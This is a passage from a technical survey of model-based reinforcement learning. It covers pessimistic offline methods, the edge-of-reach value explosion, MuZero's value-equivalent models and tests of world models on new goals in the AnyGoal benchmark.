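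Yu and colleagues' penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets, but on the hopper medium-expert dataset the score was 24 with the penalty and 56 without it. They also tested whether a policy could go beyond its dataset, using data from a halfcheetah learning to run and changing the reward to include jumping. Under the new reward, the best run in the dataset scored 1,809, the policy trained without a penalty scored 2,971, and the policy trained with one scored 4,017. A penalty therefore does not necessarily confine a policy to the behaviour in its dataset. However, this dataset covered an earlier policy's entire training, so the model had seen a wide range of movements.

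### What pessimism guarantees

Suppose λu is always large enough to cover the damage from the model's error, and let D be the total penalty that a plan incurs in the model.

1. The model overestimates a plan's real value by at most D. Subtracting D therefore gives a penalised value that is no higher than the real one.

2. The model also underestimates the real value by at most D. The penalised value is therefore at most 2D below the real one.

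3. The planner picks the plan with the highest penalised value. Its real value is at least that high, and so at least the real value of any other plan minus 2D for that other plan.

In the warehouse example, D is 6 for the left-hand plan and 30 for the right-hand one. Whichever plan the robot picks, it is guaranteed to do at most 12 worse than the left-hand plan and at most 60 worse than the right-hand one.

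If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount is 0.99 and error is measured by total variation, then λ is 99 in the theory. A 1% error therefore subtracts 0.99 from a reward that is at most 1. Yu and colleagues instead choose λ by tuning, and they acknowledge that their practical measure of u has no theoretical guarantee. Their proof therefore supports the idea of a penalty but does not cover the program that produced their scores.

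*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) presents a method that needs no separate error estimate. The method keeps the candidate models that fit the log nearly as well as the best one, and values each policy by its worst result among them. At the junction where the robot always turned left, both the short-cut world and the locked-door world fit the log. Turning left succeeds 60% of the time in both. Turning right succeeds 90% of the time in the short-cut world but 10% in the locked-door world, so the method values it at 10% and chooses left. That is the right choice in the locked-door world, but in the short-cut world its success rate is 30 percentage points lower than that of turning right.

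If the true model is among the candidates, this method performs nearly as well as any policy that the log covers, given enough data. The bound on its shortfall scales as √(C/n), where n is the number of logged transitions and C is the coverage ratio for that one policy, so the log doesn't need to cover bad policies. Guaranteeing the same maximum shortfall takes about 20 times as much data for a policy with a ratio of 20 as for one with a ratio of 1. For a policy outside the log's support, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

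Knowing which parts of the state affect which others can reduce the number of combinations a log must cover. Suppose a robot has carried heavy boxes and crossed wet floors, but never both at once. The ordinary coverage ratio for a plan that does both is infinite, because the log contains no such case. Uehara and Sun show that if each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one, the log needs to cover only those smaller groups. This works for the robot if the load affects only battery use and the floor affects only grip, but if slipping depends on both, the log must include heavy boxes carried across wet floors.

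Kidambi and colleagues' bound on the loss depends on how soon a good policy leaves the region where the model is reliable. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, values run from −100 to 100. If the best policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair at step T, the loss is at most 200 × 0.99^T, apart from sampling error and imperfect planning. That limit is 181 when T is 10, which guarantees almost nothing, and 1.3 when T is 500. They also prove that no method using only the log can do much better in the worst case. In their experiments, logs from an untrained policy led to much worse results than logs of the same size from a partly trained one. A simulated ant, for example, scored 1,001 with the first kind and 3,663 with the second.

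### Errors that every model shares

The models in an ensemble usually have the same design and are trained on the same dataset, differing only in their random starting weights and the order or sampling of their training data. Each model's error is the sum of a part that all of them share and a part of its own. Disagreement between the models measures only the second part, because subtracting one prediction from another cancels the shared error.

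The valve from the earlier example is fully open at u = 1. Four models trained on settings between 0 and 1 might all continue the straight line and predict 19.8, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.1 at u = 10. These predictions differ by at most 0.3, but the true value is 2. Hidden confounding also makes models agree on a wrong answer. In the example of the operator who turned right only when the corridor was clear, every model would learn the same inflated success rate for right turns. More data of the same kind would make the models agree more closely on the wrong number.

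Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble on data from a two-armed slot machine on which the player had pulled only one arm. The models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the other arm as about the one the player had pulled. A shared assumption, such as one about how a valve behaves, would push models towards a common answer, but nothing in this problem did so.

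Each of MOPO's networks predicts a range of outcomes, and the original penalty set u to the largest standard deviation that any of them predicted, rather than to their disagreement. This standard deviation is meant to measure randomness in the world, and it may be a poor measure of a lack of data. For example, a robot that has tossed a coin a million times should still predict a large standard deviation for the next toss, even though it has plenty of data. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original team tried only this measure, and later researchers tested others. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalised reward as a standard remedy, now usually with disagreement as u.

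### What a correct set of models adds

Many offline methods skip the world model and learn a value function, which gives the total reward that follows each action in each state and is all a planner needs. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that learning a value function can be much harder than learning a world model, even when the dataset covers every policy.

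One construction uses a family of worlds with two actions and S states. The learner has only two candidate value functions, and every policy's value function is one of them. No policy has a coverage ratio above 16. Nevertheless, any method needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as S^(1/3) to find a reasonably good policy. Multiplying the number of states by 1,000 raises this minimum about tenfold, and the minimum grows without limit as S increases. In ordinary supervised learning, having more possible inputs does not by itself make it harder to choose between two functions.

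The difficulty comes from over-coverage, Foster and colleagues' term for a log that includes states no policy can reach in the real world. These states are hard to distinguish from the reachable ones. When there are far more states than samples, most states appear at most once, so the learner rarely sees both what leads to a state and what follows it. A second theorem shows that when real policies produced the log, the number of samples must grow with a power of the number of states, S, unless it is already exponential in the coverage ratio or the length of the task.

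This is consistent with Uehara and Sun's result, because a set of models that includes the true one contains much more information than a set of value functions. Foster and colleagues' family needs a separate model for each world, even though two value functions cover all of them. The data requirement in Uehara and Sun's theorem grows with the logarithm of the number of models, and for this family that logarithm must grow with S. The theorem helps when an engineer can rule out most worlds in advance, for example by knowing the laws of motion and having only a few masses and friction coefficients to estimate.

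In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) address the same difficulty with a learner that has a set of value functions and a set of functions for the coverage ratio. Each set contains the right function for a good policy. The learner is also penalized for departing from the log's visit frequencies. For example, suppose two corridors both lead to a reward of 1, but the second ends at two doors, one of them locked, and nobody has tried either door. The log includes the turn into each corridor, and the best possible value is the same for both. Without the penalty, the method may choose the second corridor even with unlimited data, and then has to guess which door to open.

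The table compares the assumptions. A set of value functions is closed under updates if, for any function in the set, adding the immediate reward to that function's discounted value at the next state gives another function in the set.

| What the learner's candidates include | Policies the log must cover | Can it learn efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| The correct value functions | All | Not in general (Foster and colleagues) |
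| Value functions closed under updates | One good policy, with pessimism | Yes |
| A good policy's value function and coverage ratio | That policy, with a cost for leaving the log | Yes (Zhan and colleagues) |
| The true transition model | One good policy, with pessimism | Yes (Uehara and Sun) |

Zhan and colleagues note that assuming the candidate set includes the true model is even stronger than assuming closure under updates. It has a practical advantage, though, because adding more candidate models can't violate it, while adding one value function to a closed set can make the set no longer closed.

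An engineer can't confirm from the log that the true model is among the candidates. Suppose she considers only models in which a right turn succeeds between 70% and 90% of the time, all of which fit the log perfectly. The pessimistic method will value a right turn at 70%, the worst case among these models, and choose it over a left turn, valued at 60%. If the door is locked, the right turn will succeed only 10% of the time.

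### Perfect dynamics and failed policies

If penalties work by guarding against model errors, a more accurate model should improve the results, and a perfect one should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, without changing the rest of the training procedure. This left no uncertainty, so the penalty was zero. The table gives average scores for MOBILE, a leading penalised method, and RAVL, a method proposed by Sims and colleagues.

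| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
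| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is the length of the simulated runs. To stop model errors from building up, these methods start from a logged state and run the model for only a few steps. They then train a value function Q on the resulting transitions, using the update

Q(s, a) ← r + g·Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The right-hand side uses Q's own estimate at s′, a step called bootstrapping. The estimate at s′ improves only if s′ also appears on the left-hand side of some other update.

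Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one position at a time, the log contains positions 0 to 3, and each simulated run starts from a logged position and lasts two steps. The robot can reach position 4 on its first step, so it will also try actions there and learn their value. It can reach position 5 only on its second and last step, so it will never act from there. Training will therefore use the value of position 5 without ever correcting it. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states.

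A wrong value in an untrained state can spread and grow. Suppose every reward is zero, but the network's estimate at position 5 is always 5% higher than its estimate at position 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, each update multiplies the value at position 4 by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. After 600 updates, the value is about 12 billion times what it was at the start. The policy makes this worse by favoring actions that lead to the untrained states with the highest estimates.

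In real training runs without a penalty or other correction, estimated values on a walker2d dataset passed 10 billion. Model errors don't explain this growth, because the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million per step. Its average predicted reward was 3.96, the same as the true average.

The strongest evidence comes from a simpler environment, where a point moves around a plane and the learner has the exact rules of motion. Training with runs of 10 steps instead of the full 30 made the values explode and the policy fail. Sims and colleagues then supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up about 0.4% of the states in training, and the policy learned successfully.

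RAVL trains at least ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate in each update. Their estimates tend to be similar where they have been trained and to differ at edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest one prevents runaway growth in the value estimates. The method is still pessimistic about values, but not about transitions. It roughly matches the best penalised methods when it uses learned models, and it still works with the true dynamics. As with any ensemble, an overestimate shared by all its members could go uncorrected.

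Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked mostly by accident, since model uncertainty tends to be high far from the log, where edge-of-reach states also lie. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was between 0.27 and 0.49 on three logs, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't strongly support it. Making the model perfect in the main experiment also removed the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy itself does harm. With a perfect model, an engineer could simply run full-length simulations. Kidambi and colleagues trained their policies with a different algorithm, so the result may apply less to their experiments. Sims and colleagues add that models of these benchmark tasks are unusually accurate, and that model errors may matter more elsewhere.

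Even so, the hopper results make it hard to judge a world model by the score of a policy trained in it. An imperfect model led to a score of 113 and a perfect one to 6. A fault in the learning method can lower the score even when every prediction is right, and a penalty can raise the score by hiding that fault. Testing whether the model is valid requires comparing its predictions with real transitions for the states and actions that the policy visits.

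### Longer runs in the model

Ni and colleagues fix the problem by making the simulated runs much longer. Over H steps, the training target consists of H predicted rewards plus g^H times the value estimate at the end. With a discount factor g of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.007 after 500, when an error in it hardly matters. Longer runs also give model errors more time to build up, so Ni and colleagues use disagreement to decide when to stop a run instead of subtracting it from the reward. A run ends when disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the log, and many runs last for hundreds of steps.

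Their method averages 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion logs, compared with 83.6 for the best penalised method. When they stopped runs at a level of disagreement that 10% of the logged data exceeds, the average fell to 22.5 and the value estimates were far too high. The same failure therefore occurs with learned models, as Sims and colleagues' explanation predicts. The average also fell, to 65.9, when the ensemble had 5 models instead of 100.

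*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a run when it enters an unreliable region, much as MOReL does, but gives the final state a reward of zero forever. The learner therefore never has to use an untrained value there, although it will undervalue any good route that passes through such a region.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same tradeoff between short model runs, which rely too much on value estimates, and long ones, which accumulate model errors. Its models predict the result of several actions at once, so a long run needs fewer predictions. However, they must learn from short sequences of actions, which a dataset covers less thoroughly than single actions. Ignoring later rewards can favor the wrong policy. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)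 constructs a task in which a policy that takes immediate rewards looks best over a limited number of steps but isn't the best over the whole task. This error comes from the objective, so a perfect model wouldn't remove it.

### How strong the penalty should be

Ni and colleagues use a two-armed slot machine to show how a strong penalty can reduce winnings. The familiar arm pays out half the time, and the log contains no pulls of the other arm. A large enough penalty makes the policy choose the familiar arm forever. Their own policy has no penalty, keeps track of earlier results, and can try the new arm. If it tries the new arm five times in 100 pulls and then settles on the better one, it wins about 90 times when the new arm pays out 90% of the time and about 48 times when that rate is 10%. The penalized policy wins about 50 times in either case.

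Uehara and Sun had already proved that a learner doesn't need a penalty if it averages over models, weighting each by its probability given the log. The guarantee then holds on average over the learner's prior, not for every possible environment. The slot-machine policy also collects new data while in use. Five losing pulls cost little, but trying five unfamiliar doses could seriously harm a patient with septic shock.

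Adding a small penalty to Ni and colleagues' method made almost no difference to its average score on the D4RL locomotion logs, but the strongest penalty they tried lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely between logs. On the hopper's medium log, for example, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Their method did best on logs of poor behaviour and on varied logs of moderately good behaviour. It did worst on narrow logs, where it was among the best methods for only 3 of 15.

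Choosing the penalty weight is also difficult for planners that work from images. Jing and Boularias, who penalise unfamiliar predicted states, tried four weights on each of three tasks. For rope pushing, the smallest weight worked best, and the largest lost most of the improvement. For moving cloth, the second-smallest worked best. Their main results use the best weight for each task, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a weight chosen in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for policies meant to run on real robots, where trying several weights means running several policies that may be unreliable on the robot.

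Benchmark researchers usually avoid this problem by using the simulator. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each log based on the finished policy's performance in the true environment, and they note that the methods they compared against did the same. The scores therefore show what these methods can achieve when someone can test many policies and keep the best. An engineer who has only a log would have to choose the settings by off-policy evaluation and would face the difficulties seen in the sepsis studies.

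## MuZero's model and the policies it can judge

MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, produces its own log by acting on its plans, unlike offline methods, which plan from a log that someone else produced. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game, whereas MuZero had to learn how moves change the game. MuZero also set a record on a suite of 57 Atari video games. Its model never learns to predict what the board or screen will look like.

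### Predicting only what the search uses

MuZero's network has three parts. An encoder turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a proposed action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes any hidden state and outputs its value and a prior, which is a probability for each action.

In training, MuZero encodes one moment of a recorded game and feeds the next five recorded actions into the dynamics function. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with how the game went afterwards, and the prior with how often the search tried each action at that point. Training does not require the hidden state to hold enough information to reconstruct the screen.

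Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that models trained to reconstruct observations use most of their capacity on details that may not matter. MuZero's search uses the policy prior to decide which imagined action sequences to try. It evaluates each sequence by adding the predicted rewards along it to the predicted value at the end, so it doesn't need predicted observations.

### Value equivalence

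*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines what such a model has to get right. A one-step value update takes a policy and a function that gives every state a value, and returns the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

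Suppose a left turn at a junction leads with equal probability to room A, worth 10, or room B, worth 0. A model that always predicts room C, worth 5, is wrong about the next room every time, but its update for a left turn is correct. If a new task changed only room C's value, to 8, the update would be wrong.

The larger the sets of policies and functions are, the fewer models qualify. If they include all policies and all functions, only an exact model does. If the robot can turn left, turn right or go straight on, the three policies that always take the same action are enough to cover all the others. Every other policy is a state-by-state mixture of these three, and Grimm and colleagues prove that equivalence carries over to mixtures. But if the set contains only the policies that always turn left and always turn right, a model can be exact for both and predict anything for going straight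 on.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a weaker condition that is closer to MuZero's training. It requires only that the model give the correct total value for each policy in the set. A model that meets this condition can still be wrong about policies that mix those in the set. Suppose a left turn at the junction leads to room X, but the model predicts room Y. A second left turn is worth 5 in either room, while a right turn is worth 0 in X and 10 in Y. If the model is correct about everything else, it gives the correct value for always turning left and always turning right. But it gives turning left and then right a value of 10, when the real value is 0, and a planner may well choose that plan.

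If a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, the best plan in the model is also the best in the real environment, even if the model includes transitions that are impossible there. One such model of a small grid world contained many diagonal moves that the real grid did not allow. The guarantee can fail if the model is not required to be correct for even one of these policies, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it. Grimm and colleagues also show that a simplified version of MuZero's training loss limits the value error only for the policy that produced the data. When they added the values of past policies to the training, the median Atari score improved slightly.

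### Tests on unfamiliar policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how quickly the model's accuracy falls as policies become less familiar. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so randomness could not cause the model's errors. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the real total.

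The predictions for the agents' own behaviour policies were almost perfect over short horizons but worsened over longer ones, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. He et al. then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to choose. This pattern appeared in all three games and seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the behaviour policy varied its actions less.

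Many of those sequences are ones that no sensible policy would choose. A more relevant test saved copies of each agent at different points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. If an agent's model doesn't rate a better policy as better, the agent is unlikely to find that policy by searching more. The models' advantage on their own policies was weaker in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps.

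To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated values with random simulated play in the model. They also compared the learned prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than search with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, search improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than with the true dynamics. It never beat the prior in Breakout.

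These searches simulated up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, although training had covered only 10, so some of the failure may come from long simulations rather than unfamiliar actions. The complete MuZero agent also has a value network, and throughout training it performed much better with search than without. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the dynamics model but weaker evidence about the agent as a whole.

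### How the prior limits the search

MuZero's search repeatedly tries the action with the highest score,

Q + P·c·√N/(1 + n),

where Q is the action's average value so far, P is its prior and n is how often the search has tried it. N is the number of tries for all actions together, and c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly.

Suppose a familiar action has a prior of 99% and a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An unfamiliar action has a prior of 1%, and its value starts at 0 because the search hasn't tried it. The search would first try the unfamiliar action after about 1,600 simulations. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, so it would normally never try that action. With a uniform prior over the two actions, it would try the unfamiliar one by the third simulation.

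In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that searches guided by the learned prior stayed closer to the actions it favoured and had smaller value errors than searches with a uniform prior. The prior's effect is thus similar to that of pessimism in offline planning, although it reflects how often the search has chosen an action rather than how uncertain the model is. It will also steer the search away from unfamiliar actions that the model predicts correctly.

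Much larger searches can still work well. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and it matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, suggest one reason for the difference. They added a decoder that turns hidden states back into images and found that errors grew over longer simulations in all five games, but generally less in the two board games. In Go, the value predictions also varied between too high and too low, so their average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single prediction.

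Averaging does not help when the errors are all in the same direction. In Pong it made no significant difference, though the errors stayed within limits. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations.

### The case for value-directed training

The best argument for value-directed models is that a model with limited capacity has to be wrong about something, and errors matter less when they concern things that don't affect reward, such as the static on a television in the background, an example from Dann and colleagues. Grimm and colleagues tested this idea in three small environments by restricting the models' capacity. Value-directed training led to better policies than maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the logged transitions most probable, and the advantage was largest under the tightest restrictions. However, their data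 came from uniformly random actions, so the tests did not cover the case where some actions are missing from the data.

Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, extend the argument to logs from a different policy. They start from the sum behind the simulation lemma, which adds up the model's single-step errors in predicted value along the policy's real path. Their loss therefore averages

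w(s, a) · (E_model[V(s′)] − V(s′))

over the log, where s′ is the state that actually followed. The weight w is the coverage ratio, which is 20 for the policy that always turns right when only 5% of logged turns go right. An error of 2 in the predicted value after a right turn adds only 0.1 to an ordinary average but 2 to the weighted one.

Nobody knows the correct weights and values, so the method considers a set of candidates for each and chooses the model whose worst weighted average is smallest. If the sets include the right functions, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most that worst average times the discount factor. A similar bound on the loss from planning in the model is twice as large. An engineer can check some of these conditions by running the candidate models, but others depend on the real environment. The target policy must also stay within the log's support.

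In *Minimax Model Learning*, the proposed method's error in estimating a policy's value on a cart-and-pole task was nearly ten times smaller than that of maximum likelihood. An older value-directed loss without the weights did far worse than either. But a model chosen to evaluate one policy can be poor for planning. In a noisy linear system where all the candidate models were noise-free, the method chose a model with incorrect matrices because it gave a better value estimate. Unlike the model with the correct matrices, the chosen model would not have led to the optimal policy.

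### When the loss prefers a wrong model

Value-directed losses can also be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one, even with unlimited data. Jiang shows this for a simplified version of MuZero's loss that compares predicted and real rewards along recorded action sequences. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms at random. Turning left earns 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, while turning right earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In the recorded data, the robot turns at random.

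The true model picks a room at random, so its predicted reward is off by 1 half the time, and its average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model predicts a third room in which either turn earns 1/2. Its predicted reward is always off by 1/2, so its squared error is only 1/4, and training to minimize squared error selects it over the true model. A robot that looks at the room before turning can earn 1 every time, but the wrong model predicts that this policy earns 1/2.

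Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace this bias to the randomness of the model's own predictions. The loss adds the variance of those predictions to the error it is supposed to measure, so minimising it leads to models with too little variance. Because a model can produce as many samples as needed, one can estimate this variance and subtract it. In the example of the two rooms, the correction lowers the true model's loss from 1/2 to 1/4. The two models then tie, so even the corrected loss doesn't show which one is right, although comparing the predicted room with the real one would.

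The correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid tasks, but made less difference for a simulated dog. A deterministic model like MuZero's avoids the variance problem, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, there is a deterministic model that gives the right expected value one step ahead. But such a model predicts only one next state, so a search through it cannot plan a different action for each room.

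Jiang's other counterexample uses a deterministic environment. The real reward depends only on the last of H actions. A wrong model, whose state records the whole action sequence, predicts the correct reward for every sequence except turning right every time, for which it predicts 100. If the logged actions are random and H is 20, a run of 20 right turns occurs about once in a million episodes, and until one is logged, the wrong model has the same reward loss as the correct one. Yet the log covers the state-action pairs at each step well, with a coverage ratio of at most 2. This coverage is enough for maximum likelihood because it compares predicted states with logged ones. The MuZero-style loss compares only rewards, so it needs coverage of whole trajectories, as importance weighting does.

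### What the agent's own play corrects

An agent that acts on its plans can discover some of these errors. Suppose a robot's model predicts that a right turn will succeed 95% of the time, but the real rate is 10%. The robot chooses it over a left turn that succeeds 60% of the time, keeps failing, and adds those failures to its training data. But if the model predicts 30% for a right turn that would succeed 90% of the time, the robot turns left. Left turns succeed as often as predicted, and the robot collects no evidence that its prediction for right turns is wrong.

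MuZero reduces this problem by adding random noise to its choices in board games and by sometimes choosing actions that its search tried less often. In Atari, this second kind of exploration decreases during training. Suppose the search tries one action 49 times and another once. MuZero chooses the second action 2% of the time in the first half of training, 0.04% of the time in the next quarter, and about one time in 6 million in the last quarter. It never chooses an action that the search didn't try. Since the prior learns from the search's choices, a rarely tried action can also get a lower prior, which makes the next search less likely to try it.

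Rerunning MuZero's search on old games with the latest network improves the training targets for recorded situations, but it cannot reveal the outcome of a move that nobody made. A version called MuZero Reanalyze uses this method. It reached a median Atari score of 731% of human level after 200 million frames of play per game, compared with 431% for the best earlier method.

Dann and colleagues collect data by looking for the policy with the largest absolute difference between its real and predicted values, so undervaluing a good policy counts as much as overvaluing a bad one. They prove that finding this policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the model's estimated error there. The learner then has to run policies in the real environment because the model may be wrong about them, including policies that the model predicts will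 do badly.

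## World models given new goals in familiar environments

MuZero's model was most accurate for the policy that produced its data, but a new goal usually calls for a new policy. Suppose a robot has learned to push a block onto a target, and we now want it to cross the table without touching the block. The table, block and motors haven't changed, so a model that has learned how they work should still be useful. *AnyGoal*, published in October 2026, tests this by training world models on attempts at one goal and testing them on another in the same environment.

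### Learning the habit instead of the action

Let T(s′ | s, a) be the real probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the expert takes that action. If we group the logged transitions by state alone, the next states follow the distribution

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. A model that ignores its action input fits the log best when it predicts T^π, which describes what usually happens next.

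Suppose the block is to the right of the robot's hand, and the expert moves the hand one unit right 95% of the time and one unit left 5% of the time. The average movement is 0.9 units right. A model that always predicts 0.9 has a mean squared error of 0.19 on the log, so training somewhat favors a model that uses the action. If the expert always moves right, a model that always predicts one unit right has no error on the log, so training no longer favors using the action, as in Xu and colleagues' proof. That model predicts that every plan leads towards the block, so a planner can't use it to find one that avoids the block.

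To look for this problem, the researchers gave a trained model the same state with nine different actions and measured how much its internal representation changed. It changed less where the goal tightly constrained the expert's behaviour. In the pushing task, for example, the expert usually heads for the block before pushing it. This pattern fits the argument, but a weak response can be correct, as when pushing harder against a wall makes little difference. The test did not compare the model's responses with real outcomes.

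### Familiar parts in new combinations

*AnyGoal* has four base tasks and eight variants, with 400 test episodes per variant. The researchers checked that each factor in the variants, such as the agent's position, the block's angle or the action, took only familiar values. At least 99% of the values had to lie within the training range, and at least 95% had to be reasonably typical of the training data on each of two statistical measures. Every factor passed. A separate test measured how rare the full combinations of state and action were in training.

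These checks can miss a new relationship between two familiar factors. In one variant, a gripper holds a cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces. The gripper's angle and the cube's angle are each familiar, but the contact depends on the difference between them, which is new.

The researchers tested five models that work from images. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its own compact representation. The Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) uses the same kind of network but is also trained to infer the action from two successive representations. DINO-WM uses a fixed image encoder trained on other data. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three more models received the simulator's true state, so they did not have to interpret images.

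For each model, a planner searched for a 25-step action sequence whose predicted endpoint was closest to the goal. It executed the whole sequence and could then replan once. The table gives success rates in percent, with base tasks in bold. The last column shows a true-state model with the same type of predictor as LeWM.

| Task | What the agent does | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True state |
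|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | Goes through a gap between rooms | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| TR-Route | Follows a triangular route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | Pushes a T-shaped block to a target | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 93 |
| Avoid-T | Reaches a corner without touching the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | Pushes the block into a different pose | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 71 |
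| Push-T Antigoal | Pushes the block away from the target | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 81 |
| **Insert-Peg** | Puts a peg in a slot | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 74 |
| Avoid-Peg | Moves the arm around the box | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 92 |
| Extract-Peg | Takes the peg out and places it elsewhere | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 17 |
| **Cube** | Picks up a cube and places it | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 30 |
| Cube-Hop | Moves the gripper without the cube | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 95 |
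| Cube-Diagonal | Moves the cube with an edge grip | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 19 |

All four image-based models in the table did worse on Stack-T, Push-T Antigoal and Extract-Peg than on the corresponding base tasks. IRASim, which is not in the table, succeeded in only 5% of Push-T episodes and 2% of Insert-Peg episodes even before the goal changed.

Results also differ between tasks partly because some tasks are harder than others. Cube-Hop does not require moving the cube, which helps explain why the true-state model does much better on it than on the base task. The researchers trained models only on the base tasks, so the results do not include the most direct comparison, which would be with a model trained on each variant.

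### Perception and dynamics

On Avoid-T, the true-state model succeeded in every episode, while LeWM succeeded in 27%. The log therefore contained enough information to learn how the agent moves, and LeWM's failures probably came from how it represented or compared images. Familiar positions in a new combination can produce an unfamiliar image, which the encoder may represent incorrectly. Even if it represents the image correctly, distances in its representation may not accurately reflect how close a plan comes to the goal.

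TwoRoom helps separate these explanations. Only the agent's position changes there, so the new route contains no unfamiliar images that could explain a drop in success. DriftWorld's success rate fell from 90% on the base task to 73% on the new route, even though its prediction error was about 99% lower. LeWM's success rate fell from 89% to 81%, while its prediction error hardly changed.

Contact with objects causes problems even for models that are given the true state. All three true-state models did worse on the four variants that involve moving an object, but as well as before or better on the four that do not. On Extract-Peg, the one-step error of the model in the table was 54 times its error on the base task. A harder planning problem could explain some of the lost success, but not the larger prediction error.

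These error ratios can be misleading because some of the starting errors are tiny. On Cube-Diagonal, the error of the true-state model in the table rose 940-fold, from 0.000056 to about 0.05, while another true-state model's error fell from 0.052 to about 0.03. The first model's final error was less than twice the second's, and both models succeeded in 19% of episodes.

Access to the true state doesn't set an upper limit on planning success either. On the Cube base task, SMWM succeeded in 73% of episodes and the true-state model in 30%. With the true-state model, the planner measures distance to the goal using all 15 state variables, including the gripper's opening and speed, which don't count towards success. It may reject useful plans because of these irrelevant differences.

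### When recombination is justified

*AnyGoal* includes a proof that a model can predict new combinations correctly if four conditions hold:

1. The state contains everything that affects the next step, and the new goal leaves the dynamics unchanged.
2. Each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current state and action.
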